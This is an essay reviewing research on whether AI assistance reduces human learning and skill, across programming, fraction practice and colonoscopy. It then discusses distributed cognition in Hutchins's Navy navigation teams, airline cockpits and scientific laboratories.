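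In 2018 the Social Sciences Replication Project repeated one of the 2011 paper's experiments, testing whether hard trivia questions make people think of computers, and did not get the original result. The project did not retest the finding about memory, so the failure neither confirms nor refutes that finding. Even if the finding is correct, it is not evidence of a weaker memory. Someone who doesn't bother to learn a number stored in her phone remembers where it is instead, and could still learn it if she had to.

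Adhikari also reports a finding by Fisher, Goddu and Keil that may be more troubling. Searching the internet led people to overestimate how much they knew, as if they had mistaken access to information for knowledge in their own heads. A person who makes this mistake won't know when she needs to check something.

Such worries are very old. Norman recounts that Socrates, in Plato's dialogue, objected to books because a reader can't question them and the text never changes. Norman replies that readers in the late Middle Ages did what Socrates thought impossible and argued with their books sentence by sentence. If modern readers don't, he says, the fault is theirs. An AI system does answer questions, so Socrates's complaint doesn't apply to it. But unlike a book, it will also do the reader's work for her if she asks.

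### Learning to program with an AI assistant

The simplest possibility is that AI help leaves people's own abilities unchanged. Wiles and colleagues found roughly this when consultants without technical training used AI for data science. The consultants could do more with the AI but lost the extra ability when they lost access to it, and the researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton. Shen and Tamkin (2026) describe this result in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* and ask whether AI might also stop people from learning something they would otherwise have learned.

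The participants in one experiment were 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant based on GPT-4o for help. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, and then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and understanding the ideas behind the library.

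The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it 67 percent, according to InfoQ (2026), a software news site. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 52 people. The AI group was about two minutes faster on average, which could easily be chance. But everyone in that group finished both tasks, while four people in the other group ran out of time. The quiz gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more.

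People used the assistant in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
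| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored almost the same as the average programmer without AI. Hutchins's account predicts this, since they left the explaining to the assistant and did the programming themselves. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have already been more curious or more able. If so, telling everybody to ask about concepts would help less than the table suggests.

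This trial is good evidence that AI help can reduce learning within an hour. It can't show that anyone lost a skill, because nobody knew Trio at the start, or how long the gap lasts, because the quiz came straight after the tasks. It also used an old assistant that answered questions in a chat window. It seems likely that, as Shen and Tamkin expect, people learn even less with AI agents, which don't require them to spend time working out what to ask, but the trial did not test this.

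### Practising fractions, puzzles and contest problems

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested a skill that most adults already have by asking 354 people in the United States to solve 15 fraction problems online. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. It already had the solutions, so they could get one just by typing "answer?" The sidebar disappeared without warning for the last three problems. The AI group solved 57 percent of these, while the control group, which had worked alone throughout, solved 74 percent. The AI group also skipped 20 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for the control group. Because participants were paid the same regardless of performance, Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

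Part of that gap probably came from a design flaw that Liu and colleagues point out. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying answers. This rule and a separate attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with AI. A second trial, with 667 people, used a short test without AI to decide whom to exclude. The effect remained but shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with the AI group solving 71 percent of the final problems and the control group 77 percent. The difference in skipping was too small to rule out chance.

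In the second trial, 61 percent of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. All the groups had similar scores on the opening test, which makes it less likely that the answer-seekers did worse because they started out worse at fractions. But that test had only three easy problems, so it was a weak measure of ability.

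People don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes. Those who asked for answers had less practice before the hardest problems, and they may also have got used to quick solutions, as Liu and colleagues suggest. Either could cause a drop that disappears by the next day. Liu and colleagues worry that such effects might add up over months of use, but we can't tell from a 15-minute session whether they do.

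Research on students covers longer periods. Liu and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and later did worse without it. A version of the chatbot that guided students instead of just giving them answers reduced the harm but did not remove it. Liu and colleagues also cite Barcaui (2025), who found that undergraduates still did worse some time after AI-assisted coursework. Of the work on learners, Barcaui's result comes closest to showing a lasting effect, but it concerns material that students were supposed to be learning, so it suggests that they learned less, not that they lost something they once knew.

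In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available on request, and then alone again. When help was cheaper, they asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse afterwards without it. People who find puzzles hard presumably ask for more help, so some of that difference may have existed from the start.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the largest study, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. It found that users whose practice records looked more like AI-assisted practice generally improved more slowly. This was not true of users on the rosters of two elite competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Among recent entrants who reached the collegiate contest, those whose practice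 shifted most towards the AI-assisted pattern tended to do better without AI.

The study suggests that some people can use AI heavily and still become very good without it. It doesn't show that AI is harmless for talented people. According to the paper, entry to these contests depends on skill without AI, so anyone who had let AI replace practice would probably not have qualified. The slower growth among ordinary users may also have other causes, because nobody assigned users to practise with or without AI.

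### Do doctors lose a skill they already have?

Researchers need to follow experts for months to show that a tool weakens an existing skill. The best-known attempt concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

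*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years of experience. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In a similar period afterwards, they found them in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations done without AI.

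A fall of six percentage points is large, and it remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was also used to detect polyps, which may be how a skill starts to fade when a tool takes it over. If using AI does make doctors worse at working without it, trials that compare examinations with and without AI on different days will overstate its benefit.

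But there are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme at the start of 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. In the later period, even doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, no better than they had done without it a few months earlier. A change in patients or workload would explain why detection rates were low both with and without AI, but so would doctors becoming less attentive whether the AI was on or off. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

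*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence beyond the Polish study that doctors had lost skill after using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) later reported a trial in Norway whose results point in the opposite direction from the Polish study's. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was withdrawn. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

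The seven fairly inexperienced doctors had a detection rate of 31.9 percent before they used AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent after they lost it. The last figure is inflated because the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in that phase. When Pedersen and colleagues took account of which doctor had done each examination, the gain over the starting rate almost vanished. The six experienced doctors' rates hardly changed across the same three phases, at 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent. On average, after several months of using AI, these doctors were about as good at finding polyps without it as they had been before.

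Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it completely, so a loss of attention might last only as long as doctors keep using AI. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the AI. It didn't help them find more polyps, and a tool that takes over none of the work shouldn't weaken a skill.

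The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss. Its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a true fall from about 28 percent to 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The results for the inexperienced doctors are uncertain too, because three of them did few examinations in the last phase. All seven also had many months to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden some harm. Pedersen and colleagues raise a similar problem with a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which found that doctors' detection rates without AI didn't fall after their hospital adopted it. The study lasted three years, long enough for ordinary learning to make up for a loss.

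These studies indicate that people who let AI do their work often learn less from the work, and may do worse immediately after losing access to AI. Whether AI causes experts to lose skills permanently is still unknown, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why. Controlled studies can measure what people learn but follow too few people, while companies' records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what anyone can do without AI. Fair comparisons are also becoming harder to run. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 percent of participants told not to use AI used it anyway.

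### Why someone still has to be able to judge

Perhaps none of this matters if the tool is always available. Norman thinks people greatly overrate the unaided mind. Audiences pay to watch performers give the cube root of a banknote's serial number, but he calls such skills unessential, and the rest of us get by with paper and calculators. He is surely right about cube roots, and nobody should refuse a calculator just to stay good at long division.

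Checking a tool's work takes knowledge that the tool can't be relied on to supply. If an AI system writes a program, somebody needs to notice when the program is wrong. For this reason, Shen and Tamkin designed their quiz to test whether people could find errors and understand what code does. They left out questions about writing code, since a programmer can easily look up the correct punctuation. The AI group fell furthest behind on finding errors, the skill they would need most when the assistant made one. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, also concluded from the trial that people will still need to catch errors and guide what AI produces.

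The difference matters more for someone who is improving their tools than for someone who only wants today's task done. Suppose an AI assistant suggests ten changes to a toolmaker's equipment. Six would make it better, and four would make it worse by the same amount. If she adopts them all, she gains the equivalent of two improvements. If she recognises three of the four bad ones and adopts the rest, she gains five. If her judgment then fades until she recognises only one, she gains three, even though the assistant is as good as ever. Any bad change she misses also becomes part of the equipment she uses to make the next change.

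Better assistants would reduce the problem. If nine of the ten suggestions were good, she could adopt everything and gain eight, more than she gained with good judgment and the worse assistant. Other tools can also do some of the checking, such as programs that automatically test new code. But she would still need a way to find out whether the suggestions were that good and whether the tests checked the right things. Someone who has lost the ability to judge can't find this out herself, and if Fisher, Goddu and Keil are right about internet searches, she may wrongly believe she can.

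## How does a ship's navigation team compute and adapt?

On the bridge of a large ship, several people divide up one calculation, and most of them can catch the others' errors. Edwin Hutchins's study of US Navy navigation teams is the best-known account of how such a group works.

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), Hutchins recalls that he came to the subject almost by accident. In November 1980 he was on a Navy ship bound for Seattle, studying the men who ran its steam engines. After most of a week below the water line he wanted some air, so he spent the last hours of the trip on the navigation bridge. He logged 61 engine and helm commands in 75 minutes, but the navigation team interested him more. In 1984, as a civilian psychologist at a Navy laboratory in San Diego, he was free to study whatever he liked, and he chose navigation, which he knew from navigating racing yachts. He set out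 to study how individual navigators think, but after his first period at sea he saw how much depended on the way the thinking was spread among them.

The evidence is unusually direct. Seifert and Hutchins (1989) report in *Learning from Error* that they watched teams on several ships during real operations. They took notes throughout, made long audio recordings on two ships, and recorded sound and video on another. All the conversations in Hutchins's book come from recordings, though he changed the names of the people and the ship. Button (1997), in *Book Review*, has little patience with the book's theory but admires its description of the work, and doubts that anyone unable to navigate could have written it. In a mariners' forum thread called *The Technology of Team Navigation*, one contributor says Hutchins's account matches what they saw on Navy bridges from 1972 to 1987.

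### One bearing on its way to the chart

One person can navigate a ship in open water, but entering or leaving port may require more calculation than any individual can handle, so a team takes over. On the ship that Hutchins calls the *Palau*, a helicopter carrier based in San Diego, the team had up to ten members. They determined, or "fixed", the ship's position about every three minutes in a routine called the fix cycle. Keller and Bazerman (1996) describe its steps in *Review Symposium*.

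The team fixes the position by measuring the directions of three landmarks. A bearing is a direction given as an angle clockwise from north, so a lighthouse due south of the ship bears 180°. Suppose that one landmark is a lighthouse to the south-west, bearing 214°. A sailor stands on each side of the bridge with an alidade, which is a telescopic sight with a scale of bearings inside it. The scale gets its reading from the gyrocompass, an electrically driven compass that points to true north. At a signal over the telephone circuit, the sailor on the lighthouse's side takes the bearing, which then changes form several times:

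| Where the bearing is | What form it has | What somebody has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Alidade | A hairline against a scale | Find the lighthouse, line up the hairline and read the scale |
| Telephone circuit | The spoken digits "two one four" | Report them without talking over anyone else |
| Bearing log | The written number 214 | Write down the digits and repeat them aloud |
| Hoey, a tool like a protractor | An angle | Set the tool to 214° |
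| Chart | A straight line through the lighthouse | Draw the line and see where it crosses the others |

Meanwhile, another sailor measures the depth of the water. The navigator and an assistant supervise, interpret the results and give orders to the helmsman.

Each person in the chain has an easy task. The sailor at the alidade has to know which building is the lighthouse, but not where the ship is. The plotter, who draws the lines, has to know where the lighthouse is on the chart and may never look at the real one. In a 1990 passage quoted in Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, Hutchins says that each change of form "is a trivial task for the person who performs it". Done in the right order, these tasks together compute the ship's position.

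Hutchins uses "computation" to mean a process in which a physical arrangement that represents something, such as a hairline against a scale, produces another arrangement in a different medium, and so on until the answer appears. These steps can happen in people's heads or on paper, but an observer can watch most of the navigation team's steps directly. Philosophers dispute whether a team that computes in this way also literally thinks.

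### Why the plotter draws three lines

A single bearing on a lighthouse shows only that the ship is somewhere on a line through it. A bearing on a second landmark gives another line, and if both bearings are right, the ship is where the lines cross. But two lines nearly always cross somewhere, even when a bearing is wrong, so the crossing doesn't reveal the error.

Suppose the lighthouse is one nautical mile (1,852 metres) away and somebody writes its bearing as 241° instead of 214°. The line on the chart swings round the lighthouse by 27° and misses the ship's true position by 1,852 × sin 27°, or about 840 metres. With only one other line on the chart, the plotter would put the ship at least that far from its true position and would see no sign of the error on the chart.

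A correct third line would pass through or very near the true position. Because no measurement is perfect, three good lines form a small triangle, and the plotter assumes the ship is inside it. If one line is far off, the triangle is large, and the plotter is bound to notice. Seifert and Hutchins point out that the plotting procedure is itself designed to detect errors in this way, using one extra bearing per fix.

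A large triangle doesn't show which line is wrong, so somebody has to check. Comparing the depth of the water with the depth printed on the chart may help. The team also has positions from radar and satellite, and from dead reckoning, which means estimating where the ship is from its last position, its heading and its speed. According to the mariners' forum, a separate group elsewhere in the ship plots the position by radar at the same time, partly for comparison and partly in case fog hides the landmarks.

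### Many mistakes, caught inside the team

All the teams that Seifert and Hutchins watched did their job satisfactorily but made a surprising number of mistakes. Team members caught and corrected virtually all of them, so the finished positions gave little sign of how many there had been. Seifert and Hutchins give no counts, which makes it hard to judge how good the teams were. Any error that neither the team nor the two observers noticed would also be missing from their account.

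They think some error is unavoidable, and not only because people get tired or distracted. A navigation team has to train replacements while it works, because experienced members leave and some of the job can be learned only by doing it with other people. Beginners will make mistakes as they learn.

The navigation team is good at catching errors partly because of the order in which its members learn their jobs. Beginners start with the simplest work, such as reading bearings, and later move on to jobs like plotting, which use what the beginners produce. Sailors therefore move through the jobs in the same order as the data. A plotter who receives a strange bearing has usually spent months taking bearings and knows how they go wrong. Managers hired from outside a firm may have access to everybody's work, but they won't have that knowledge. Seifert and Hutchins say that such teams don't have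 to be organized this way, and apparently nobody on the ships intended it.

People also catch different mistakes because they think about the same number differently. For the sailor at the alidade, a bearing may be just three digits read off a scale. The plotter has to turn it back into a direction, which makes an absurd bearing easier to notice. Sailors at the alidade therefore often let through errors that they could have recognised if they had thought about where the landmark was. Seifert and Hutchins suggest giving them a picture of the full circle of directions instead of the partial display they had, but warn that a sailor who knows roughly what the bearing ought to be may start reading the expected number off the scale. In the computer models of groups that Hutchins describes in *Cognition in the Wild*, more communication between members likewise did not always help.

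Some ships appoint an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations and only watches how the others do them. This makes it more likely that someone will ask whether the answer fits the ship's actual surroundings. But the team then has one fewer skilled person to do the work, and an evaluator who looks mainly at results may find an error later than someone doing the work would. Seifert and Hutchins say they know of no way to quantify such trade-offs.

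Catching an error is also a chance to teach. In one reported case, it was noon and the ship was directly west of the harbour. Someone asked a novice how far west the ship could go and still be back at 1600. The novice measured how far it could travel in an hour and marked off four of those lengths westward from the harbour entrance. A more experienced sailor objected that if the ship kept going west to that point, it would not be back by 1600.

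Some invented figures show the mistake. Suppose the ship was 10 miles out and making 10 knots, or 10 nautical miles an hour. The novice's mark would be 40 miles out, so the ship would reach it at 1500 and get home at 1900. The right method is to set aside the hour needed to get home from the present position, then spend half of the remaining three hours going west. The ship turns round at 1330, 25 miles out, and arrives on time. The novice had instead worked out, correctly, how far a ship can go in four hours, and an instructor who sees this knows what to explain.

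Everyone who hears such a correction can learn from it. Seifert and Hutchins suggest that even people who already know how to do the sum can learn how to correct others by hearing it done well. That would be an upgrade in the strict sense, since a team that teaches better will learn more from each later mistake, but they did not measure this effect. Feedback on the bridge was sometimes only a complaint or an order to do better, because the person who noticed the mistake was busy with another job. Trained people also keep leaving, so a team could learn something from every error and still not improve from one year to the next.

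Replacing some of the people with machines does not simply remove their errors. *On Your Watch Automation on the Bridge*, which examines the grounding of the ship *Royal Majesty*, argues that automation creates new kinds of error and makes errors take longer to notice. When a sailor mumbles a bearing, the shipmate on the other end of the line can notice right away.

### When the gyrocompass failed

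The team's work is usually routine. But in the case that made Hutchins's study famous, an engineering breakdown disabled the gyrocompass while the ship was entering harbour. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes what the team did next.

On many large ships, the magnetic compass is now a backup for the gyrocompass, according to *Compasses*, a chapter of a navigation manual. It was once the only instrument a navigator had for finding the ship's heading, but it is harder to use than the gyrocompass. Without the gyrocompass, a sailor at the alidade can measure only a relative bearing, the angle between the ship's bow and a landmark. To convert that into a bearing from true north, the team needs the ship's true heading, which the magnetic compass gives only after two corrections. One is for deviation, an error caused by the ship's own magnetism that changes with its heading.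 The other is for variation, the angle between magnetic north and true north, which differs from place to place.

For the lighthouse, the sum might go like this:

```
   349   heading by magnetic compass
 +   1   deviation
 +  14   variation
 + 210   relative bearing
 -----
   574
 - 360   a full circle
 -----
   214   true bearing
```

Both corrections here are easterly, so the navigator adds them rather than subtracting them, as he would westerly ones. In an exercise in *Compass Conversions*, another chapter of the manual, a compass heading of 223.5° with a deviation of 1.5° west and a variation of 7° west gives a true heading of 215°. A lighthouse at a relative bearing of 83° then has a true bearing of 298°.

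The arithmetic is easy at a desk, but on the bridge the team had to do it for three landmarks, again and again, while the ship moved through the harbour. Each fix took nine additions, three for each true bearing, whereas it had taken none when the gyrocompass was working.

A quicker method adds the first three numbers in the sum only once, since they are the same for every landmark as long as the ship doesn't turn between sightings. This gives 349 + 1 + 14 = 364, or 4° after subtracting a full circle. If the three relative bearings are 210°, 262° and 318°, adding 4° to each gives true bearings of 214°, 266° and 322°. That takes five additions, two for the shared part and one for each landmark. In general, *n* landmarks take 3*n* additions by the long method and *n* + 2 by the short one. The shared part is the ship's true heading, and one person can work it out while another waits for the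 relative bearings.

The team settled into this stable division of labour only after what Hutchins describes as a "rather chaotic search" through different ways of doing the arithmetic and sharing it out. He remarks that, in retrospect, the result looks like the sort of solution one would hope to get from a designer. Some of the changes seem to have come from people thinking about the problem, but in his view the division of the mental work came about without a designer, because individuals kept adjusting to whatever was immediately in front of them.

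Suppose, for example, that one sailor is doing all the sums and falling behind. A second sailor, who is standing by the compass, has the deviation table to hand and starts adding the deviation to the heading before he calls it out. The first sailor asks him to add the variation too. The second sailor now has the total ready before the relative bearings arrive, and the first sailor uses it three times because nobody asks for a new one until the next fix. Each man has only made his own next step easier, but together they have cut nine additions to five, perhaps without either of them noticing.

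This is what Hutchins means when he says that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did. The team was already working in an efficient way when nobody on the bridge could have described it. People may well have understood it later, once they could observe it.

A recording can show that nobody announced a plan before the new pattern appeared, but someone might have had one in mind and not stopped to explain it in a crisis. Hutchins's reading still seems more likely, because people who already had a good plan would probably have spent less time floundering. However, the evidence comes from one team on one day. *Robust Embodied Navigation* describes how Hutchins later went back to his videos of ship navigation to study how teams cope with disturbances. He hypothesized that navigators cope partly through how they use their bodies, which a study of the arithmetic alone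 would miss.

The shortcut also has a drawback, because an error in the shared number rotates all three lines on the chart by the same angle. The lines will usually still form a suspiciously large triangle, but if the ship is on the circle that passes through the three landmarks, they will meet at a single point in the wrong place. Nine separate additions are slower, but a mistake in one of them usually spoils only one line.

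### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

Hutchins found a similar arrangement in a much smaller group. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* draws on more than 100 flights he observed from airline cockpits and on his own experience as a pilot. The paper describes the standard procedure on the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, an airliner, and doesn't follow any particular crew.

An airliner's wings are shaped for fast flight, so as the aircraft slows to land, the pilots have to extend panels called slats and flaps, which make the wings larger and give more lift. If the pilots extend them too late, the wings may stop holding the aircraft up. Extending them much too early strains the panels. The right speeds for extending them depend on the aircraft's weight, so they differ for every landing, and the pilots need them at the busiest time of the flight.

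About half an hour before landing, when there is less to do, one pilot reads the plane's weight from a display. If it shows 121,600 pounds, the pilot opens a booklet to the card for 122,000. The card lists the lowest safe speed for each wing setting, from 227 knots with nothing extended to 177 with the slats out, down to a landing speed of 128 with full flaps. The pilot props up the card where both pilots can see it and reads out the speeds. Each pilot then slides small plastic markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds around the edge of their own airspeed dial. Neither has to remember the speeds for the rest of the approach, because they can see that it is time for the next setting when the needle gets near a bug.

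Speed bugs, like the shopkeeper's checklist, change the task but not the user's memory, although people commonly call them memory aids. In Hutchins's phrase, the bugs are part of how the *cockpit* remembers. He means that the crew records the speeds in one place and uses them to guide its actions some minutes later, and that an observer can watch most of this process.

As on the ship, people compare several copies of the same information. On the final approach, both pilots check their speed bugs against the card and against the other's dial, and say aloud that they have done so. The dials would also match if both pilots had copied the wrong card, but that mistake is easy to spot because the card has its weight printed on it and normally sits a few inches below the display of the actual weight. Hutchins never saw a crew fail to set the speeds, but he adds that crews do sometimes miss such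 things and that some of these cases are reported in the news.

Pilots have also found an unplanned use for one marker, the orange bug that shows their target speed on the final approach. One pilot has to speak up if the aircraft is more than five knots off that speed. The base of the bug is about ten knots wide on the dial, so the pilot can check whether the needle points at any part of it instead of subtracting. Pilots made this improvement without altering the instrument. An engineer who had written the specification for a similar instrument on Boeing's 757 and 767 told Hutchins that the specification didn't state how wide the base should be. On the drawings, the base was narrow enough to cover only one large mark at a time, so that pilots could read the scale.

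### Who improved the charts?

During the emergency, the navigation team restored a good part of its lost performance but did not exceed its original level. At the worst moment, a fix took nine additions and nobody was sure who should do them. The team reduced this to five, which was an impressive recovery, but the day before, the gyrocompass had made all of them unnecessary. The ability to recover is still valuable, since a team without it might have put the ship aground.

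We also don't know whether the team got better at finding solutions. The members may have learned how to manage without a gyrocompass, so that if it failed again they could go straight to the short method, but that would solve only one problem. To test for a more general improvement, we would have to give them a different breakdown, such as the loss of the telephone circuit, and see whether they reorganised faster than a team that had never been through an emergency. Hutchins had no such comparison. The ship would also lose what the sailors had learned when they left, unless somebody wrote it down or taught it to the next crew.

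Improvements in the tools have lasted longer. A chart contains the results of surveys that nobody on the bridge could have repeated even in three years, let alone in three minutes. Its makers measured the distances and directions between landmarks so that the plotter only has to draw lines. Hutchins describes this as spreading a computation over time, because people work out part of the answer, and the means of getting the rest, long in advance. Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science who also wrote for the *Review Symposium*, points out that even some of the landmarks at Point Loma, by the entrance to San Diego harbour, were put there for the map.

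Some of this knowledge is hidden in rules that look like common sense. Hutchins's *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight* (2010) discusses the "three-minute rule" for finding a ship's speed, which a sailor can use for an entire career without knowing why it works. Navigators take the distance in yards that the ship has covered in three minutes and drop the last two digits, so a ship that has gone 1,500 yards is making 15 knots. The rule works because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and a nautical mile is about 2,025 yards, so a ship making one knot covers about 101 yards in that time. The exact answer for 1,500 yards is 14.8 knots, which is close enough for navigators to use the rule. A team that fixes its position every three minutes can get its speed almost directly from the chart.

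Hutchins argues that if we look for the source of every achievement inside individual heads, we will mistake a difference in equipment for a difference in intelligence. Navigators in Micronesia crossed open ocean without charts or compasses, using the stars and a detailed mental picture of where the islands lay. The sailor reading an alidade is not cleverer than a Micronesian navigator, and as an individual probably has a much easier job.

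Hutchins presents the team's recovery from the emergency as a small example of the process that must drive cultural change, including the long development of the tools. In his account, many small adjustments, most of them made for immediate reasons, gradually build up into better practice. This may be right about habits and divisions of labour, but it is less convincing for instruments. According to *Compasses*, people put a great deal of effort and money into understanding the magnetic compass scientifically and working out how to compensate for its errors. That was deliberate research by people who weren't dealing with an immediate emergency at sea.

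They also had advantages that the navigation team lacked, such as time to try ideas that might fail and results from many voyages to compare. A team in a narrow channel has to use the first arrangement that works. Latour raises a related objection, that applying routine knowledge may be very different from producing new knowledge, and complains that Hutchins doesn't answer it. He thinks Hutchins could have, because sociologists studying scientists at work found many of the same things that Hutchins found among sailors. But the sailors Hutchins recorded were using charts and compasses that other people had improved elsewhere.

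## Do research groups and their instruments think as one system?

In many laboratories, people build the devices they use and rebuild them when they don't work well enough. This makes a laboratory a closer model of an improver than a ship's navigation team, which doesn't usually build its own instruments. Several researchers have studied laboratories as distributed cognitive systems.

### Brain cells in a dish

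The cognitive scientist Nancy Nersessian and her colleagues spent several years in biomedical engineering laboratories at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They watched researchers, interviewed them repeatedly, and traced the history of their devices. One laboratory grew rat neurons in a dish with electrodes in its base that could record the cells' activity and stimulate them. The researchers wanted to know whether a network of these neurons could learn.

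The neurons kept producing bursts, in which cells all over the dish fired at nearly the same time. The researchers regarded the bursts as noise and looked for ways to quieten them. Meanwhile, one graduate student built a computer simulation of a dish. It produced bursts too, but the researchers could watch activity spread through the whole simulated network, whereas they could record from the real dish only at its electrodes. They noticed that bursts tended to follow similar paths, so they devised a way to measure a burst's path, rather like tracking a moving centre of mass. They applied this measure to the living dish and could then use the bursts as a signal to train the network.

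The group changed its equipment because of what the equipment had shown, and the change helped with the next experiments. Nersessian holds that the student and the simulation reasoned as one system, since nobody could have pictured so many cells firing at once. As with Otto's notebook, one could equally say that a clever student used a tool well. Neither description implies that the laboratory would solve its next puzzle any faster, though it now had a simulation it could reuse.

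### Who gathers the data at a cyclotron?

In the mid-1980s the philosopher Ronald Giere spent considerable time observing the Indiana University Cyclotron Facility, where physicists fired light ions at heavy nuclei to study their structure. He took many photographs and sometimes went to great trouble to photograph an instrument without any people or other instruments in the picture. By the time he wrote *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition* (2002), he had decided that isolating the instruments this way was completely mistaken, because what mattered was how the people and machines worked together.

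The control room had a light table in one corner. To check whether a theory fitted their results, physicists could lay the sheet with the predicted curve over the sheet with the data points and compare them by eye. Giere came to think that the physicist and the two sheets together produce the judgement. He had earlier thought that such pictures help scientists organise what they know, and that the judging happens in their heads. The light table turns a hard comparison into something a person can see, much as writing numbers in columns makes long multiplication easier.

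Giere thinks the cyclotron's accelerator, detectors, computers and staff gather the data together, so asking who gathers it is a bad question. Their social organisation affects how they do so. The people who watched the data come in were most likely professors who had helped design the experiment. Full-time laboratory employees might have looked after the detectors, and technicians without doctorates probably kept the beam in tune.

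If researchers and their instruments form one cognitive system, that system needs a boundary. The cyclotron ran on electricity from a power station, which burned coal from mines in the western United States. Giere excludes the mines because they only enable the machine to produce results, whereas the person tuning the beam affects which results it produces. If the laboratory sent its data to a computer in Montana for processing, that computer would be part of the system.

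This rule is sensible as long as it covers only things designed to affect the results. Giere is inclined to include anything that affects their quality, even by accident and without anyone knowing. But then a power station whose voltage sometimes dipped, shifting the beam, would count as part of the physicists' cognitive system because of this fault. He says the point isn't worth arguing over, and he may be right when the aim is to describe a laboratory. It matters more for anyone who wants to say that a system has improved, because they need to know what belongs to it.

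### Hundreds of physicists and one result

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina studied much larger groups at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) she compared them with molecular biology laboratories. The physics experiments she followed lasted for years and involved several hundred people. She concluded that the knower in such work is the experiment rather than any person. Giere quotes her as finding that in molecular biology "the person remains the epistemic subject", or knower.

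The search for the Higgs boson shows what she had in mind, although it ended after her book came out. Giere's *The Role of Computation in Scientific Cognition* (2003) describes the plan. An accelerator in a tunnel 27 kilometres round would make particles collide inside a 7,000-ton detector called ATLAS. Theory predicted what patterns the detector should record if a collision produced a Higgs boson. Deciding whether those patterns had appeared would take separate experts on the hardware, on the software that collected the data and made the images, and on the theory. In 2012 the ATLAS team and the team running a second detector announced that they had found the particle. The ATLAS paper had nearly 3,000 authors.

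Knorr Cetina argues that the long author lists on physics papers, and the rules behind them, reflect the fact that no individual or small group could produce the results. The rules are evidence of how physicists share credit, but not necessarily of who knows what. Film credits also list everyone who worked on a film, without showing that the crew knows anything as a group.

Her better evidence is how physicists talked. Through meetings, reports and informal stories, people working on one part of an experiment kept learning about the others, so that in principle anyone could see what needed doing next. People on the navigation bridge similarly hear one another's mistakes, but the experiments involved hundreds of people over several years. She even writes that the stories give an experiment "a sort of consciousness". Giere thinks she was led to this claim by assuming that all knowledge requires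 a knower, and that a knower must be conscious.

Giere also thinks Knorr Cetina draws the contrast between physics and biology too sharply. He argues that a single biologist working with an instrument is already a small distributed system, and that the physicists form one with more people. That seems right, but it doesn't undermine her main observation that nobody at CERN can follow an experiment from beginning to end, as a biologist often can.

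### Does the whole system compute?

Hutchins would extend the word "computation" to everything that happens between the landmark and the chart. Giere accepts that a laboratory is a cognitive system, but he doubts that all of it computes. A sailor's alidade turns a direction into digits, so it is close to an ordinary computing device. In a particle detector, everything from the collision to the tracks left by the new particles is only physics, until a machine turns the tracks into digital data.

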